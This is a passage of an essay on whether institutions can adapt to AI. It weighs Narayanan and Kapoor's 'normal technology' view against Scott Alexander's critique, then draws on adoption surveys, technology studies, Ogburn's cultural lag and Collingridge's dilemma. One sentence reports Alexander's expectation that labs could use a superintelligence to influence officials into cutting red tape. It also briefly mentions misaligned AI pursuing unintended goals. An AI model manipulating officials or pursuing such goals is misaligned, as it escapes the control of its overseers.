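A strong optimist can accept these criticisms and still appeal to the base rate, the share of similar past alarms that proved justified. Suppose that 95 of 100 comparable alarms proved unjustified, either because the danger was imaginary or because society dealt with it easily. With no other information, the next alarm has a 5% chance of being justified, or odds of 1 to 19. To raise this to an even chance, a critic needs evidence that is 19 times as likely to appear if the alarm is justified as if it is not. A frightening scenario isn't enough, because people can invent one for a harmless technology.

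This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on whoever claims that AI is an exception, as Ohm does. The critic has to identify something about AI that would stop the usual ways of coping from working. Jaak Tepandi, an Estonian computer scientist, tries to do so in *Closing Thoughts*. He thinks that adaptation mostly made humanity stronger in the past, but that it relied on habits of expansion and conflict, such as thinking "If we don't do it, they will", which may not work with AI. That is the right kind of reason, but his brief statement gives no evidence for it.

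However, a government can be right to prepare for a disaster that probably won't happen. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a loss of $100 billion, it is worth paying for whenever the chance of the loss exceeds 1%. The 5% in the example is well above that. Thierer would reply that precautions usually cost more than they seem to, because nobody sees the useful products they prevented. He may be right about a particular rule, but to show it he would have to estimate that rule's costs and benefits, and he can't do that from the general record of human adaptability.

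## The critics' case that optimists turn a choice into a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor rely less than Thierer on humanity's general record of adapting, and much of their confidence comes from how careful organisations have been with AI so far. Their critics reply that this care is a choice, so it may not last or be shared by bolder people. Scott Alexander made this case most fully in a 2025 response for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are hoping for a world in which cautious people run the AI companies and wise institutions deliberate at length before adopting anything. He hopes for that world too, but wants to prepare for one in which executives are reckless, most of a profession takes up AI within a year, and the institutions responsible for that profession barely notice.

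### Careful hospitals and impatient doctors

Narayanan and Kapoor took much of their evidence of caution from their earlier research on about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems use simple, decades-old statistical methods. They conclude that adoption trails invention by decades in high-stakes work, largely because complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they might be used.

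Alexander thinks this is the wrong sample. In the 2010s such tools were among the few areas where AI seemed useful, and only organisations could adopt them. A hospital that wanted software to predict sepsis had to hold long meetings, pay a supplier millions of dollars, connect the software to its own systems and train its doctors. Even the boldest hospitals are probably careful. But a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether anything is missing without consulting anyone. Alexander, a doctor himself, reports that he and a growing number of his colleagues do this regularly. He cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He concludes that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace of adoption.

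Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that such numbers combine risky uses with routine ones. The American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but its survey counted transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is far below 76%, so the two surveys probably asked different questions or reached different doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider asking for a second opinion sensible, since even an unreliable system can catch a mistake. They expect malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation to stop most doctors from handing their decisions to ChatGPT.

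Some of these safeguards work less well when doctors bypass their hospitals. A device regulator can inspect a product that a company sells for medical use, but it has less to inspect when a doctor consults a general chatbot. Malpractice liability still applies whatever software the doctor used, though a lawsuit comes only after the harm. Alexander has good evidence that individuals adopt AI without institutional approval, but this doesn't show that they escape institutions altogether.

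Slow adoption is also weak evidence about AI itself. A hospital that takes ten years to replace its fax machines may take just as long to adopt a revolutionary invention as a trivial one, so the delay reflects the hospital more than the invention. Narayanan and Kapoor would largely agree, since they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep growing fast. But slow adoption also poses a problem for their view, because an institution that is slow to use AI may be just as slow to write rules for it.

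### Laboratories, governments and militaries

Most of Alexander's argument concerns three kinds of adopter that he considers more important than hospitals. AI labs face little regulation, know how to use their own models and already use them for research. He expects that research to lead to superintelligence, which the labs could use to overcome other obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. He also cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week, and press reports that President Trump's staff may have taken a tariff formula from a chatbot. The government denied those reports, and the main evidence for them was that four popular models recommended the same method.

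The third adopter is the military. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay because, they said, it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. Alexander appreciates their honesty but thinks the omission is serious, because the American military depends on civilian companies for its most advanced AI, so military considerations could stop the government from restraining those companies even when it otherwise should.

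This argument is stronger than the one about tariffs because it identifies an institution whose interests as a customer conflict with its duties as a regulator, and it would hold even if superintelligence were impossible. Alexander adds that when he wrote, no bill on catastrophic misalignment (an AI system causing disaster by pursuing goals its makers did not intend) had become law. American states have since passed laws on the most advanced models.

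The argument about laboratories depends more on what AI will become. A laboratory that automates its research will have better models sooner, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that limits outside the laboratory would still hold. If they are right, fast adoption by a few hundred researchers matters much less than Alexander believes. Figures on ordinary workplaces can't settle whether those limits would hold.

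### The lesson of early March 2020

Alexander compares the optimists to people who underestimated COVID-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the virus. "Growthers" extrapolated from the rapid growth in cases to a pandemic. "Base-raters" acknowledged the same growth curves but thought the very bad scenarios unlikely, since most of the world doesn't change quickly most of the time. Cowen noted that base rates are often more reliable than experts. He had not decided which school was wiser, though his concerns were rising.

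Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor make the base-raters' mistake when they discuss catastrophic misalignment. They call it a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true danger may be zero and that further research could show this. They contrast it with nuclear war, where they think more observation would do little to reduce the uncertainty. Alexander replies that forecasters have no firm basis for estimating the risk of nuclear war either. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. He also argues that even if the distinction were sound, it would be a mistake to act as if an uncertain danger were known to be zero.

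Waiting for certainty was dangerous in 2020 because cases grew so quickly. Suppose cases double every three days and a city needs three weeks to prepare its hospitals. Cases will multiply by 128 in that time, so a city that wants to be ready for 100,000 cases must start when it has about 800. At that point the base-raters still appear to be right. If the city waits because of their forecast, the forecast helps cause the disaster they thought unlikely. A forecast that institutions will cope with AI could do similar damage if institutions rely on it and don't prepare.

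The comparison with Covid has limits. Alexander chose a case in which the alarm proved justified, and he acknowledges others in which it didn't, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. He replies that he only wants people to use ordinary judgement about uncertain risks. But in March 2020 doctors could count the sick and extrapolate from the numbers. With AI, researchers can measure how fast its abilities are growing, but that doesn't measure how fast its harms are growing.

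Alexander also argues that people should take sensible precautions now even if the most radical changes are 50 to 100 years away, which is his guess at what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They have given no such figure. He points to problems that earlier generations let grow, including climate change and bacteria that resist almost every antibiotic. Institutions had decades to deal with these problems and used that time badly, which counts against the idea that a technology is safe if it develops slowly.

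The historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues more broadly, in *Against historic normalization*, that people who face an uncertain future look to history and usually find a story with a reassuring ending. The nuclear arms race is one of his examples, because people remember that governments managed it. His argument is a good reason to ask why someone chose a particular precedent, but a reassuring precedent can still be the right one.

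### Normal in economics, abnormal in risk

Derek Thompson accepts part of each side's case. In his May 2026 essay, he found that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, the economy looked much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable. He was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, he thinks AI could quickly become dangerous in many new fields and is unlike earlier technologies because of its emergent capabilities (abilities that appear without being designed).

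Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their guide that people who mix the two views risk contradicting themselves. But they also write that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other, which is roughly what Thompson does.

His summary of the normal technology view also describes a choice as if it were a forecast. He writes that, on this view, it is normal for a technology to go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation eventually catches up, as happened in American meatpacking and coal mining. People had to demand, pass and enforce those rules, but "eventually" makes regulation sound like a stage that industries pass through.

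### Average users and leading users

Newer figures have replaced the August 2024 survey that Alexander and his opponents first argued over. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Census Bureau results for American workplaces. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* gives results for employees in August 2026. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,000 workers that summer on how much time AI saved them.

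| Source | Across the workforce | Among leading users |
|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg | 25% of workplaces use AI | More than 60% do in computing and publishing |
| Gallup | 53% of employees use AI at least a few times a year | 16% use it daily, and 44% do in technology |
| Lazer and colleagues | 55% of workers do not use AI regularly | 9% save eight or more hours a week, over half of all the hours saved |

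Both sides can cite these numbers because they are asking different questions. The effect on the economy depends on total use, and the millions who rarely use AI add almost nothing to that. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* that generative AI accounted for 6.3% of working hours in May 2026 and saved 2.2% of them. If the estimates are comparable, the share of hours spent using AI is well above the 0.5% to 3.5% estimated for August 2024. But even if firms turned every saved hour into extra output, they would produce only about 2% more.

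The job figures also look fairly normal. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. These announced cuts reached a record 38,579 in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 in October. Goldman regards the expected wave of layoffs as delayed, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. Layoff counts also miss jobs that companies never advertise. Outside manufacturing, Goldman found that employment grew more slowly where firms used more AI.

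A few reckless organisations can create most of the risk, even when the average organisation is careful. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 organisations, 990 are careful and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, while ten are reckless and each has a 30% chance. The group would cause about four accidents a year on average, and the ten reckless organisations would cause three of them. A survey would still correctly find that 99% of the organisations were careful. So evidence about typical hospitals can't resolve Alexander's worry about the boldest adopters.

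The surveys do little to confirm his worry either. The leading users they identify mostly have ordinary jobs, such as programming and banking, and someone who saves eight hours a week with AI isn't necessarily doing anything dangerous. No employee survey measures what criminals, intelligence agencies or the research teams inside AI laboratories do. The figures show that use is very uneven, which is consistent with a small group creating most of the risk, but they don't show that such a group exists.

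Gallup's figures give better support to Alexander's claim that people adopt AI before their institutions do. Only 26% of the employees surveyed said that their employer had communicated a clear plan for AI. Since 53% used it at least occasionally, at least 27% were using AI without having heard of a clear plan. Some of that use may be trivial, and an employer can permit something without having a plan for it. Still, many people are not waiting for their organisations to decide what to do about AI.

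In November 2026 the damage from a small number of AI users seemed to be spreading to everyone else. Thompson (2026), in *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, describes a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration that halted every flight in the United States, amid failures at Microsoft, United Airlines and several banks. He blames a combination of a growing number of AI attackers, long-neglected computer systems and companies' hurried software repairs, which broke other things. If he is right about the repairs, part of the damage came from the attempt to adapt. Three quarters of American workplaces were not using AI at the time, but they could still be hit by a grounded flight or a system failure at their bank.

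### What the optimists reply

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because they felt his response "mostly talks past us". He treats AI's ability to improve itself as the central question, and they barely discuss it. They also think he and others confuse diffusion with deployment, which can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the charge that they turn a choice into a forecast. When the *AI 2027* forecasters ask them to describe 2035 or 2045, they refuse, because they think human and political decisions could lead to very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. This is a fair defence against the charge of determinism, but it makes their prediction harder to test. If institutions behave carelessly, they can say that people ignored their advice, even though their prediction of careful adoption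 has failed.

Optimists also have a good point about the critics' forecasting record. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, published predictions for the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but he conceded in a discussion with one of them that his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. If a forecaster can predict the technology accurately but still misjudge its social effects, people should distrust confident forecasts of institutional failure as well as of success.

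### Whether resistance is a form of adaptation

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism of some pessimists' accounts, in which AI causes catastrophe gradually as people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. He considers these accounts technologically deterministic because society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that might slow it down, such as protests, strikes and new laws. Jedlička thinks serious conflict is more likely than quiet decline. He imagines a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI opposing a bloc of people it has displaced.

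He points to early signs of resistance, including hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt companies' training data, and the 2023 contract campaign in which the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI. He also argues that people may act before AI reaches the abilities they fear. If enough of them expect a superintelligence, their response could redirect or stop its development, making the prediction false. He calls such a change of course a "social singularity".

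This would answer part of Alexander's worry, because institutions that respond to a warning don't have to wait for a disaster. But resistance counts as institutional adaptation only if it leads to changes that reduce the harm. A strike can do that if it ends in a binding contract, while a riot may lead only to arrests. Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and he accepts that their direct effect was often short-lived. He warns that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, because societies have often corrected themselves in the past but may not be as lucky with an AI more intelligent than people.

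People also tend to resist the uses of AI they can see. Lazer and colleagues found that 54% of Americans would not support a new AI data centre in their own community, while 22% would. Residents can stop a data centre from being built, though the company may build it elsewhere. They have much less chance of stopping a secret military programme or a laboratory's use of AI in its own research, which are the uses that worry Alexander most.

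## The view that technologies limit what society can do with them

Jedlička argues that if people expect a superintelligence, they may redirect or stop its development. Whether they can depends partly on how much choice the technology leaves them, which scholars have disputed since the 1980s. Social constructivists emphasise how much choice people have over a new technology. Langdon Winner and others reply that people lose much of that choice once they have built the technology, and that a few technologies offer little choice to begin with.

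### How the bicycle got its shape

The best-known constructivist study is about the bicycle. In the early 1880s the standard machine was the penny-farthing, with a very high front wheel and a small back one. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, objected that histories tend to treat the penny-farthing, in hindsight, as a step towards the modern design. At the time, makers were selling several rival machines, and nobody knew which would last. Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 had a low front wheel and a chain driving the rear one, so it looks like the ancestor of today's bicycle, but it failed commercially.

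Pinch and Bijker begin with relevant social groups, each made up of people who give a machine the same meaning. Most penny-farthing riders were "young men of means and nerve" who rode for sport, and to them a high wheel meant speed. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each turn of the pedals carried the rider the length of the wheel's circumference, about 14.7 feet for a 56-inch wheel and 10.5 feet for a 40-inch one. Makers therefore built higher wheels. Women and older men saw a machine that threw its rider over the handlebars when it hit a stone, so makers lowered the wheel and moved the saddle back for them. Pinch and Bijker use the term interpretive flexibility to describe how groups understood the same machine in different ways, which led to different designs.

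Closure comes when the groups regard the problem as solved. John Dunlop and his allies promoted the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists didn't think vibration was a problem, many engineers thought the tyre would slip on muddy roads, and messenger boys laughed at it. Then a racing bicycle with air-filled tyres beat every rival, and the racers and the public accepted the tyre as the answer to a different problem, how to go as fast as possible. By 1898, everyone understood a "safety bicycle" to have low wheels, a rear chain, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

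This account explains why a design won without assuming it was bound to win. It also allows for non-technical solutions. For example, a new machine could solve the difficulty of riding a high bicycle in a skirt, but so could a change in attitudes to women in trousers. Such a change in attitudes is close to what optimists mean when they say that norms adapt.

But closure is not the same as institutional adaptation. Pinch and Bijker say that a controversy can close without anyone solving the problem in the ordinary sense, as long as the groups involved believe it is solved. The makers of the Facile bicycle advertised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. If every cyclist had believed the advertisement, the controversy would have ended even though riders were still falling off.

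The bicycle's own properties also mattered. Cyclists decided that speed was important, but a larger wheel covers more ground with each turn regardless of what they value. Pinch and Bijker reply that nothing made the racetrack the natural test of a tyre, since a track may not resemble an ordinary road. That is true, but after choosing that test, the racers had no say in which tyre was faster.

### Designs that settle political questions

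One of Winner's two claims in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) is that people can settle a political question by how they design or arrange something. His most famous example is the parkways of Long Island, where the New York official Robert Moses built some 200 low overpasses. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses of the time. Winner, following Moses's biographer Robert Caro, wrote that Moses wanted to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who usually travelled by bus, away from places such as Jones Beach.

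A technology can have such an effect without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes in a single pass, and bred tougher, less tasty tomatoes to withstand it. The machine saved growers five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even as production rose. By the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner blamed a long-standing pattern in which agricultural colleges did research that suited large agribusinesses, and he knew of no one who thought this was a plot.

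Winner compares introducing a technology to passing a law that will last for generations. He says people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, and lose nearly all of that freedom as they invest money, build equipment and form habits. He may overstate how much they lose. One of his examples is the buses, buildings and pavements that shut disabled people out of public life, mostly through neglect. Americans began to redesign them after disabled people organised in the 1970s. The old designs could be changed, but disabled people had to live with them until then, and the rebuilding cost money that better designs would have saved.

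### Technologies that need a certain kind of authority

Winner also claims that some technologies require, or at least strongly favour, a particular form of authority, however people design them. The atomic bomb is his clearest case. Any country that has one, whether a democracy or a dictatorship, needs a strict, centralised chain of command to control it. The only real choice is whether to have the bomb. Even so, a democracy can try to stop the habits of military command from spreading to the rest of its government.

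The claim is weaker for other technologies. The business historian Alfred Chandler showed that railways needed large hierarchies of managers to run trains safely over long distances, and Winner accepts that such systems at least suit central management. He leaves open whether they require it, since supporters of worker-run factories in Yugoslavia and elsewhere thought other arrangements could work equally well. The need for authority can also change with circumstances, as when a ship that may need a captain and an obedient crew at sea needs only a caretaker in dock.

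Nuclear power lies in between. Winner worried about plans to recycle plutonium as reactor fuel, because terrorists might steal it. Governments could respond with background checks, wiretaps, informers and even martial law. The legal scholar Russell Ayres predicted that after a theft, the case for "literally turning the country upside down" to recover the plutonium would be overwhelming. This is a prediction about how frightened officials would behave, and a government could decide that the loss of liberty was too great. But optimists can easily miss that a country could prevent every theft and still fail the test of adapting without unbearable harm, because its people had lost too much liberty.

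### The dispute over the bridges

The Long Island story became a standard example in technology studies, but it is probably wrong in at least one important respect. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the claim about Moses's motive to two conversations that Caro reported. One was with an engineer who had worked for Moses, and the other with a planner who had measured the bridges and inferred the motive, almost half a century after the event. Joerges found no earlier source. American parks authorities generally banned buses and trucks from parkways, with one apparent exception near Washington, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep buses out. Higher bridges would also have cost much more. People without cars could reach Long Island by train, and ordinary roads ran alongside the parkways.

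Moses did veto a proposed railway branch to Jones Beach, though historians disagree about why. If park rules kept the buses out, the exclusion was real but the bridges did not cause it. This weakens Winner's use of the example but does not refute his general claim, because a design can limit later choices even if its builder never meant it to. If New York had later decided to let buses onto the parkways, officials could have changed the rule quickly, but they would still have had to rebuild some 200 bridges.

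Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, went further and treated the story as an urban legend. In his reply, *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges (1999) quotes their view that the narrative is "essentially inconcludeable", so that nobody can settle what Moses intended. They also hold that technical objects are ambivalent in themselves. Ambivalence is more plausible for motives than for bridges. People can keep disputing what Moses wanted, but a twelve-foot bus will not fit under a nine-foot arch. Joerges mentions reports that a bus occasionally tried and was torn open.

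Joerges doubted that any object has political power in its material form, and preferred to look for that power in the words of people who speak for the object. He saw this as a more important disagreement with Winner than any about the facts. He also expected scholars to cite the bridges less often in future, but Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) use them alongside social media algorithms to discuss the politics of technology.

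### What constructivists leave out

Winner attacked social constructivism in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). He granted that constructivists had carefully studied how technologies come about, but thought they cared little about what happens afterwards. A study of the tomato harvester that ended when engineers agreed on a design would leave out the 32,000 lost jobs. He also asked who decides which groups are relevant. A researcher who follows the people arguing over a design will miss those who never had a say, such as the tomato pickers. And by focusing on each group's immediate aims, constructivists may overlook the deeper economic and cultural patterns that determine which options anyone considers.

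Pinch and Bijker partly address excluded groups. They count some people who don't use a technology as relevant, including the "anti-cyclists" who threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels. They also treat women as a separate group, at a time when respectable opinion allowed them tricycles but not bicycles. But a group is relevant only if it gives the technology some meaning. People whom a chemical is slowly poisoning may never have heard of it, and so give it no meaning. A constructivist who follows the definition strictly will leave them out, although they most need institutions to act.

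Pinch and Bijker proposed a final stage of research connecting a technology's design to its wider political setting, but they only sketched it. Later writers tried to develop it. Klein and Kleinman's *The Social Construction of Technology* (2002) adds ideas from political economy and the sociology of organisations. Feenberg's *Critical Constructivism* combines the study of particular designs and their controversies with a political critique of technological society. These are reasonable answers to the complaint about power and structure. They also bring constructivism closer to Winner's position, because a critic of society has to care about consequences.

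In a later essay that Technology and Society quotes, Winner accepted that constructivist methods are useful for reconstructing past choices, but still called them "distinctly impotent" for present ones. This seems too harsh, since knowing that early designs are open to change is a reason to get involved early. But his criticism does apply to optimists who generalize from the bicycle. Pinch and Bijker showed that several groups helped to shape a machine whose dangers fell mainly on its riders, not that the same would happen with a technology whose dangers fall on other people.

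### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes tried to reconcile constructivism and technological determinism with the idea of technological momentum, which he developed through studies of electric power and the chemical industry. Social forces are the main influence on a technological system while it is young, so constructivists are closer to the truth at that stage. As the system grows, it gathers trained staff, specialised machines, large buildings, debts and organisations whose survival depends on it. The determinist view then becomes more accurate, because the system is much harder to change and does more to shape the society around it.

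One of Hughes's cases is the German chemical company BASF. It had become expert at making chemicals react with hydrogen at high pressure, which it used to produce ammonia for fertiliser and, during the First World War, for explosives. After the war, its engineers and equipment needed new work, so it turned to wood alcohol and then to petrol made from coal. The petrol could not compete with cheap oil. By 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, had invested so much in coal-based petrol that it accepted a price guarantee from the Nazi government. Each investment had made the next one harder to refuse, although the technology did not compel the company to accept the guarantee.

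Hughes thought momentum could be overcome. American carmakers had organised their industry around large cars. After the oil embargo of 1973, drivers turned to smaller imports, and environmentalists won laws on pollution and fuel economy. The carmakers changed direction because these pressures acted on them together. This supports the optimists' view that institutions can change even a mature system, but also suggests that a single law passed late may not be enough.

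Momentum complicates the argument that slow diffusion gives institutions time, because they must learn and act before the technology becomes entrenched. While regulators learn about AI's harms, firms will retrain staff, sign long contracts and reorganise their work. By the time regulators understand AI better, it will be harder to change, a dilemma associated with the philosopher David Collingridge.

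### Competition between societies

Momentum works within a system that people have already built. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe described how competition can limit the choice of whether to build it. Societies compete economically and militarily, and those that adopt technologies that make them richer or stronger tend to conquer the others, outgrow them or persuade them to do the same. Over time, the powerful technologies spread along with the social arrangements needed to use them, even if most people would have preferred a world without them.

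Even a small advantage from a technology can leave a country that refuses it far behind, if the advantage lasts. Suppose two rival countries start with equal economies, and one grows at 4% a year because it adopts a new technology while the other refuses it and grows at 2%. After 35 years the first economy will be almost twice as large as the second, and can support a much larger army at the same tax rate. The citizens of the slower country were free to refuse the technology, but not without falling behind their rival.

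Japan's history shows both the pressure of competition and its limits. For about two centuries its rulers closely restricted the making of guns, which they could do because no foreign power seriously threatened them. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a modern army and navy within a few decades. Competition therefore leaves room for choice where rivals are weak or far away. It also does so where the technology gives little advantage, or where rivals can agree on limits and check that everyone keeps them. Dafoe's argument is about broad trends over long periods, so it doesn't predict which design a country will choose or what a particular parliament will do.

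An optimist could reply that competition should also favour societies with good institutions, since a society that handles technology disastrously will lose ground to its rivals. This is partly right, but competition rewards strength relative to rivals, and a society can be strong in that sense despite a great deal of harm. A country may win wars and markets while its factories poison their workers. If every country takes the same risk, none falls behind because of it, so competition does nothing to correct the mistake.

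### Who is in control?

None of these arguments revives strict technological determinism, since Winner, Hughes and Dafoe all leave room for people to decide. But rejecting determinism doesn't show that society is in control. When countries adopt a weapon because each fears the others, people make every decision, so the technology hasn't developed by its own logic. Yet society hasn't chosen the result in any useful sense, because nobody could have chosen a different one alone. The word "society" is misleading here because it makes many competing groups sound like one person making a decision.

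New technologies often change people's behaviour, social roles and institutions, and scholars in technology studies generally agree on this, according to Brey (2005). Narayanan and Kapoor agree too, so Winner's complaint about people who ignore technical things does not apply to them.

The point about lost flexibility applies even to people who believe that AI will change everything, because they can still overestimate how easily people will be able to redirect it. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on firms and governments having many opportunities to step in, but some of those opportunities will disappear. For example, a hospital that has dismissed its experienced staff can't quickly return to working without the software. AI may also change the institutions that are supposed to step in. Dafoe's argument raises a separate difficulty. Regulation may end safety races between firms, but no regulator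 has such authority over rival states.

Thierer is more open to this objection because he wants legislatures to act last, and if Hughes is right, that is when change is hardest. Thierer could reply that institutions gather momentum too. A regulator set up early to deal with the wrong danger acquires staff, procedures and companies that profit from its rules, and may become as hard to change as any technology. This is a good argument for early rules that are easy to revise, but a weaker one for waiting, because a legislature can repeal a bad law more easily than it can rebuild an industry.

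Critics who want much tighter control of AI also face a difficulty, because a government that tried to keep every copy of a dangerous model out of private hands would have much the same reasons to search and spy as one that had lost some plutonium. Optimists and their critics disagree partly about whether AI needs that kind of control, as the bomb does, or can be made safe through better design, as the bicycle was. Winner observed that people often argue over this kind of question, and he thought one technology could be flexible in some respects and intractable in others.

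## The view that institutions adapt, but late

A third view, between Thierer's confidence and the critics' alarm, is that institutions usually adapt to a new technology, but only after it has done a great deal of avoidable damage. The best-known form of this view is the theory of cultural lag, which William Ogburn set out in his 1922 book *Social Change*. He distinguished material culture, such as houses, machines and factories, from adaptive culture, the customs, beliefs, laws and governments through which people adjust to material things. He argued that when material culture changes, adaptive culture usually follows some years later.

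### Fifty years of industrial accidents

Ogburn tested his idea on accidents at work in the United States. When tools were simple and accidents few, the common law of negligence worked fairly well. An injured worker could sue but had to show that the employer was at fault. Machines then made accidents common, while judges made it harder for workers to win. From 1837 in England and 1841 in the United States, courts developed defences that let an employer escape liability by showing that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's carelessness.

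Workers' compensation laws replaced these lawsuits with almost automatic payments that depended on the injury. Ogburn thought the country had needed such laws since some time between 1850 and 1870. About 3.5 million men worked in industry, transport and trade in 1870, and he applied a later death rate of one per thousand to estimate that 3,500 of them died in accidents that year. But no state had a compensation law in force before 1910. Forty had one by 1920, and Ogburn dated the adjustment to about 1915, which makes the lag about half a century. If the accident rate was constant, 300,000 men died at work between 1870 and 1910, and nine million injuries kept someone from working for at least four weeks.

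Americans already had access to the idea, since Germany had a compensation scheme by 1884. Ogburn gave other reasons for such delays. Most state legislatures met only every two years. Workers suffered the injuries, but society as a whole had to approve the law, and wealthier people often had to pay for reforms that did not benefit them. "Lag" is a little misleading here, because it suggests slowness when some people had a financial reason to resist.

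The laws were also incomplete when they came. Ogburn thought the payments too low, and in most states the laws covered no more than about three quarters of employees. But they probably made work safer, because employers now had to pay for accidents. In one group of iron and steel plants, the accident rate fell by about half after 1912, although employers also had other reasons to prevent accidents, such as keeping skilled workers.

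### Does culture have to catch up with machines?

Critics have called Ogburn's theory technologically determinist because in it inventions come first and institutions then adjust. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, he thought maladjustment sets in motion "forces seeking a new equilibrium". If those forces always restored equilibrium, technology would determine society's direction, and society would always adapt eventually. The claim that society always adapts eventually is a form of strong optimism that allows for delay.

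Ogburn was more careful than this. LibreTexts' *Ogburn's Theory* says that his views and technological determinism are "far from perfectly aligned", and the book supports this. He denied that material change always comes first, and thought people could in principle prepare an adjustment in advance, though only with a great deal of planning. He also wrote that people can live with serious maladjustment and that lags might pile up until they ended in revolution, neither of which fits the idea that culture must catch up.

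A better objection is that dating a lag depends partly on a judgement about what should have happened. Ogburn dated the lag in compensation laws from when the United States *should* have had them, which is partly a judgement about fairness. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, criticises him for assuming that the parts of a culture belong together and that change has a right direction. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the idea, suggests that the concept appealed to social scientists partly because it let them seem impartial while taking sides. Ogburn's judgement is easy to defend for industrial accidents, because so many workers died, but harder to defend for another of his examples, the Hopi of Arizona. He thought they should perhaps have moved down from their hilltop villages fifty years earlier, once other tribes stopped attacking them.

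Osborne also accuses Ogburn of selecting his cases. Selection can make lags look shorter than they are, because nobody can measure a lag until it ends. Suppose institutions control one harm after 20 years and another after 40, and still have not controlled a third after 80. The average completed lag is 30 years, which excludes the longest lag.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, explained why acting early is often difficult even for people who try, whereas Ogburn's theory makes it sound like a matter of effort. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in Thierer, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, Technology Liberation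 Front, 2018).

Thierer reads the dilemma as an argument for controlling technologies before anyone has shown that they are harmful, and complains that people who make this argument rarely offer a detailed plan. That may be true of some of them, but Collingridge did propose a response to the dilemma. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that scholars cite him far more often than they engage with his work. Collingridge thought people should put less effort into predicting a technology's effects and more into keeping it controllable once it is in wide use, by preferring decisions they can reverse or correct. For example, a city could rent software by the year and keep its paper records, so that it could stop using the software at little cost. But flexibility costs money at the start, and Collingridge counted competition among the things that make mature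 technologies inflexible.

Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that experience since 1980 has been better than the dilemma suggests. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. For example, chemists already know what a new engine's exhaust gases do. People who want controls often lose the first political fights, but the argument becomes easier to win as the pollution grows and engineers show that they can reduce it cheaply. Regulators therefore catch up, but only after millions of dirty cars are on the road. Parson warns that this pattern counts as success only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible.

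He expects more trouble in three situations: when nobody yet knows how a technology does harm, when the harm depends mostly on how people choose to use it, and when one name covers many different activities. AI is one of his examples of the third. It probably fits the second too, because the same model can help a student or a swindler. But some of its harms are familiar. Police and banks understood fraud long before chatbots, so they can start work on AI-assisted fraud without waiting for new science.

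### The pacing problem and its critics

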